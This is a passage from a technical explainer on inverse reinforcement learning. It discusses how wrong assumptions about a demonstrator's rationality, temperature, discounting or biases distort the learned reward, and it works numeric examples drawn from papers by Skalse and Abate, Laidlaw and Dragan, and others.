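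max_π J_r(π) − J_r(π_k) ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k

where J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π under r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set, so a crowd of bad ones can't outvote a good one. In the example, the good demonstrator has a limit of 0.1. A reward that favours the wrong action by x gives this demonstrator a shortfall of 0.9x, so x can be at most 0.11. The bad demonstrators have a limit of 1 and remove nothing, however many there are.

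This leaves a range of gaps, from −0.11 to 1. To pick one reward, Kim and colleagues maximise the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that they assume is much worse. That assumption fails in the counterexample if the baseline acts at random, because the bad demonstrators do worse than chance. With four bad demonstrators, the rule gives a gap of −0.11, which is still the wrong preference, though adding more of them can't increase the error.

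Kim and colleagues also prove that the method can work even when every demonstrator is poor, as long as, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit excludes it. This requires limits close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls. They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

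In a second test, they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time with their method and 32% with maximum entropy. On the grid, the maximum entropy baseline used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so that comparison doesn't show how maximum entropy would have done with fitted temperatures.

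Kim and colleagues cite IRLEED as an example of fixing β in advance, but IRLEED fits the β's together with the reward. That doesn't avoid the counterexample. Suppose we fit a non-negative β for each demonstrator, without biases, to one good and one bad demonstrator who make equally many choices:

| Learned preference | Best β for the good demonstrator | Best β for the bad demonstrator | Total log loss per choice |
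|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | Fits 90% exactly | 0 | 0.325 + 0.693 = 1.018 |
| Wrong action | 0 | Unlimited | 0.693 + 0 = 0.693 |

After ten choices each, the wrong reward is about 26 times as likely as the right one, because the bad demonstrator is perfectly consistent and the good one makes occasional mistakes. Joint estimation therefore fails with a single bad demonstrator, whereas estimation with the β's fixed at 2 and 0.5 still worked with three.

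Negative β's would let us model a demonstrator who reliably picks the worse action. But reversing the sign of the reward and of every β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we would need to know that at least one demonstrator prefers good outcomes to bad ones.

IRLEED's biases don't solve the problem either, because they allow the right and wrong rewards to fit equally well, so the penalty determines which one is selected. If we fix the size of the shared gap at 1, each demonstrator who disagrees with its direction needs a bias of just over 1, so the penalty is smallest when the gap favors the action that most demonstrators prefer.

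Getting the right answer therefore takes some outside knowledge of who is reliable. Kim and colleagues' method takes this knowledge in the form of limits. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. Tightening too far can exclude the true reward. For example, if we gave one of the always-wrong demonstrators a limit of 0.05, the method would discard every reward under which the right action is better by more than 0.05.

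## What a wrong weight does to the learned reward

Researchers often have to assume a value for α or β because they don't know how reliable the demonstrator is. A wrong value usually does less harm than a wrong model of how the demonstrator decides, but it can still produce the wrong reward if the reward's scale is fixed.

### What one mistake implies

Suppose the reward for action A is 1 higher than for action B, and a demonstrator with β = 2 picks A 88.1% of the time. A program initially assigns probability 1/2 to the true reward and 1/2 to a reward that makes the actions equally good. The demonstrator then picks B.

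| Assumed β | Probability of the true reward after the mistake | Correct choices needed to bring it back to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 2 |
| 2 | 19% | 3 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 14 |

A correct choice can at most double the odds of the true reward, because that choice has a probability of one half under the rival reward. A mistake lowers the odds by a factor that grows exponentially with β.

This demonstrator makes about 7.4 correct choices for every mistake. At an assumed β of 10, or any value above about 5.8, the correct choices don't outweigh the mistakes, so with more data the program assigns a higher probability to the demonstrator having no preference. At an assumed β of 0.5, the program still reaches the right answer, but it needs about twice as many choices as at the correct β.

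A gap of 0.2 would fit the choices perfectly at β = 10, but the program can't change the size of the reward.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a larger test on simulated gridworlds, where a prior fixes the scale of the reward. The researchers chose four values of β that produced distinct behaviour, ranging from random to optimal. They fitted a reward to each type of demonstrator under all four values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. The score was the difference between the demonstrator's and the fitted model's probabilities of choosing the truly best action.

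With little data, deliberately assuming that the demonstrator was less reliable than it was gave the best results. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it, as Ghosal and colleagues had also found. A low β limits how far a few choices can move the learned reward from the prior, which helps most when data is scarce.

This evidence is limited because the score measures how well the model predicts actions, and a model can predict actions well with the wrong reward. The simulated demonstrators also followed the same softmax rule as the model. In the paper's other experiments, the researchers gave the program the β that generated the demonstrations, so those results don't show how it performs when β is unknown.

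### A softmax over the wrong values

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a soft-optimal one can behave very differently at the same temperature. Suppose a diner chooses between a café with one dish worth 1 and a buffet with ten dishes worth 0.5 each, with no discounting and α = 1.

A Boltzmann-rational diner compares the best dish in each place, worth 0.5 at the buffet and 1 at the other, and goes to the buffet 37.8% of the time. For a soft-optimal diner, the choice among ten dishes adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the buffet's value, which brings it to 2.80, and this diner goes there 85.8% of the time.

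If a program observes the soft-optimal diner but assumes Boltzmann rationality, it infers that a buffet dish is worth 1.80 more than the café's dish, when it is worth 0.5 less. The opposite mistake produces an equally large error. If each buffet dish is worth 1.5, a Boltzmann-rational diner goes to the buffet 62.2% of the time. A program that assumes soft-optimal behaviour then infers that a buffet dish is worth 1.80 less than the café's, when it is worth 0.5 more.

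The program has the correct α in both cases, and more data wouldn't help. But the difference between the models shrinks as α decreases. In the original example, with buffet dishes worth 0.5, the soft-optimal diner goes to the café more often if α is below 0.22, and the program then infers the right preference.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless when data is unlimited and the reward can take any form. It proves that a program assuming Boltzmann rationality learns a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. With any other demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally, the program can learn a reward with the wrong optimal policies. The soft-optimal diner doesn't meet the condition because they usually go to the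 buffet.

A demonstrator whose β varies from state to state meets the condition. Suppose the better road at each of two junctions has a reward 1 higher than the alternative, and a driver has a β of 2 at the first junction and 0.5 at the second. A program that assumes a β of 2 at both infers reward gaps of 1 and 0.25. It recommends the better road at both junctions, but its inferred gap is four times as large at the first junction as at the second, when the true gaps are equal.

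Ranking every policy correctly requires a much more accurate model of behaviour than identifying the best ones. As we saw earlier, the only error the soft-optimal model then tolerates is a wrong α. Skalse and Abate prove that the only error the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates is a wrong β, provided β is the same in all states. Both results hold even if the true α or β depends on the reward function, for instance because people concentrate harder when more is at stake. They don't contradict the example with β = 10, because they allow the learned reward to shrink to compensate for the wrong weight.

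Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the errors using a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if the rewards rank them in reverse. They prove that two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly identical policies under both softmax models.

At α = 1, a reward gap of 0.01 makes the demonstrator pick the first action 50.25% of the time, and a gap of −0.01 lowers this to 49.75%. A tiny error in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This worst case requires a nearly indifferent demonstrator. If α is known and the part of the reward that affects behaviour has a fixed size, sufficiently similar policies must come from similar rewards.

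Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ can put the learned reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one in any environment where actions affect the next state. This happens because potential shaping terms cancel only when γ is correct. If the demonstrator's γ differs from the assumed one by 0.001, a shaping term that gives a state a potential of 10,000 leaves an error of 10 in the reward for reaching that state. Penalizing large rewards makes such a large term less likely, but doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will be close to the true one.

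Learning the behaviour model along with the reward doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both from the same behaviour. The 2025 paper's method learns the behaviour model from data instead of assuming one.

### Mistakes that repeat

In a softmax model, mistakes are random and independent, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly for the same reason. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The reward is −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home.

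The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

Suppose the person buys the membership 90% of the time and then goes home 90% of the time. With the true rewards and exponential discounting, neither softmax model can reproduce this behaviour at any α. If a program assumes soft-optimal behaviour with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and is given the true reward of 0 for going home, it infers a reward of about 2.1 for buying the membership, wrongly attributing a failure of willpower to a strong liking for gym memberships.

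A person's false beliefs cause similar errors. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers a program that learns a reward from a person's choices between pieces of behaviour. The person wrongly believes that walking into a wall leads to treasure, so the program assigns a high reward to walking into the wall.

If the program has a correct model of the bias, however, biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators by changing parts of the Bellman equation. Some demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic, and others overestimated their control over chance events. Noisy demonstrators chose actions with a softmax and took their own later mistakes into account when planning.

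The experiments used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. After 30 steps, every type of irrationality except a distorted view of gains and losses made the reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour did, in at least one setting. Optimism helped most, followed by the illusion of control and softmax noise with β = 10.

A simulated driving task in which a car had to merge into traffic shows why. The program considered four rewards with different weights on speed. The table shows the results for three planning horizons.

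| Steps planned ahead | Log loss for the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Guessing among four rewards gives a log loss of 1.386, so the behaviour of the driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about its reward. This is because that driver merged between the other cars under every reward. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when they valued speed enough, so their behaviour showed how much they valued it. The last column comes from a separate inference method and gives the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, so 1 means they point in the same direction.

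The benefit depends on knowing the demonstrator's bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax noise with β = 10 for demonstrators who had some other bias, the results could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether anyone can identify a real person's bias well enough to benefit.

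Skalse and Abate conclude that even if the program knows exactly how a person discounts hyperbolically, the person's behaviour generally doesn't determine the reward well enough to identify the optimal policy. Chan and colleagues' more hopeful finding can also hold, because they chose from a short list of rewards and averaged over cases, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward.

### Predicting habits

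Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model repeated mistakes without naming a bias. They assume that a person picks a whole policy at random and then keeps to it:

p(π) ∝ p₀(π) exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and p₀ is a starting distribution over policies. Policies with high returns are more likely, but the person may keep to a mediocre one. Each observed action changes these probabilities, so a program can learn more about the person's habits with each action.

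Suppose a person repeatedly walks round an obstacle that is equally easy to pass on either side. A soft-optimal model gives each side a probability of 50%, whatever the person did before. Laidlaw and Dragan's model, with a prior that favours consistent habits, raises the probability of the right-hand side to 86% after one walk on that side and 95% after four.

They tested the new model on recordings, each about three minutes long, of people playing *Overcooked*, a cooperative game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens tested, the soft-optimal model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although it used no human data beyond the recording it was predicting.

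The comparison is weaker evidence against the soft-optimal model than it seems. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", and the soft-optimal model did better when Laidlaw and Dragan left those out, though the other two were still ahead. The researchers also didn't fit α to the players. They set it to 0.1 for both models because higher values gave returns close to zero. A fitted α might have improved the soft-optimal model's predictions, but it couldn't have made them adapt to a player's habits.

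A program trained to cooperate with the new model also worked better with a simulated human partner than one trained with the soft-optimal model. But giving the program a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, so the gain may not come from adapting to the partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in all these tests. They expected better predictions to improve reward inference but left that for later work.

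Lerner cites the model as one way to capture systematic mistakes. Letting a positive β vary by state is simpler and can show where a Boltzmann-rational person is careless, but it can't describe someone who reliably makes the same mistake.

### The case for the softmax as a default

Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that the softmax has advantages. If people are close to optimal, it can predict their behaviour in a new environment from little data, and robots have used it to infer a person's goal and help them reach it. A model that copies recorded behaviour needs many recordings and may not work in a new environment.

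Alternatives to Boltzmann rationality can also be too weak to reveal the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning the task. If we assume only that the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best behaviour approaches zero over time, we can generally infer the preferred action in each state but not how the others compare. If we instead assume Boltzmann rationality, we can bound the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the demonstrator visits each state. But according to the paper, perfect Boltzmann rationality is unrealistic because it requires the demonstrator to know every action's value exactly.

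The default is therefore easiest to defend when the best action is also the one people choose most often. A researcher can check this on a task with a known reward before relying on the default elsewhere. If people repeatedly choose a worse action on that task, changing β won't help, and the researcher needs a model of the mistake.

### Using the reward with another α

Even a correctly fitted reward produces different behaviour if a planner uses it with another α. For the demonstrator who picks the better action 88.1% of the time, the two actions' rewards differ by 2α. A planner that maximises return alone, with α = 0, picks the better action every time. If that action has a feature value of 1 and the other has 0, the average feature rises from 0.881 to 1 and no longer matches the demonstrator's. The planner is therefore no longer guaranteed to earn the demonstrator's return under the true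 reward.

For the commuter, the same change means heading for the park every morning. Greenery rises from 0.36 to 0.72 and traffic falls from 0.54 to 0.18. If her walks along High Street were mistakes, this is an improvement, and the same kind of correction let the helicopter controller in the 2010 experiment outperform its clumsy demonstrations. But if she walks down High Street every other day to buy bread, the planner has removed trips she wanted to make, because neither feature measures shopping.

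The right α depends on the purpose. An app that recommends one route should usually set α to zero, while a traffic forecast should keep the fitted value, or it will predict that every driver takes the same road. The soft-optimal diner is an extreme case. The diner went to the buffet 85.8% of the time, but a planner with α = 0 always chooses the café, even with correctly inferred values for every dish.

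The assumed α also matters when a planner adds the learned reward to a known one. Suppose a driver picks the nicer of two roads 88.1% of the time, and that road now has a toll that reduces its reward by 1.5. If we fit the driver's choices with α = 1, the nicer road is better by 2 before the toll, so the planner still chooses it. With α = 0.5, it is better by only 1, so the planner avoids it. The theorem that a wrong α preserves the ranking of policies doesn't apply, because it covers only the learned reward by itself.

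Using the learned reward in a new environment raises a separate problem. Because of the reward ambiguities described earlier, even a small change in the transition probabilities or discount factor can reverse a learned preference. However, Skalse and Abate prove that changing the starting point does not change the ranking of policies, provided the demonstrator could reach every state in the original environment.

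Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations from two suitable environments can remove those ambiguities. A wrong α is then harmless to a planner that only maximises return, provided the true α was the same in both environments. If the true α differed, the error does more than rescale the learned reward.

In the earlier example, two people chose between a reward of x now and y one step later, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose both rewards are really 2, the first person's α is 1 and the second person's is 2. Their log-odds of taking x are 0.2 and 0.5. If we assume that α is 1 for both, we get x − 0.9y = 0.2 and x − 0.5y = 0.5, so x = 0.875 and y = 0.75. If a planner using these values could take either reward at the same time, it would always choose x, although the two people value them equally.
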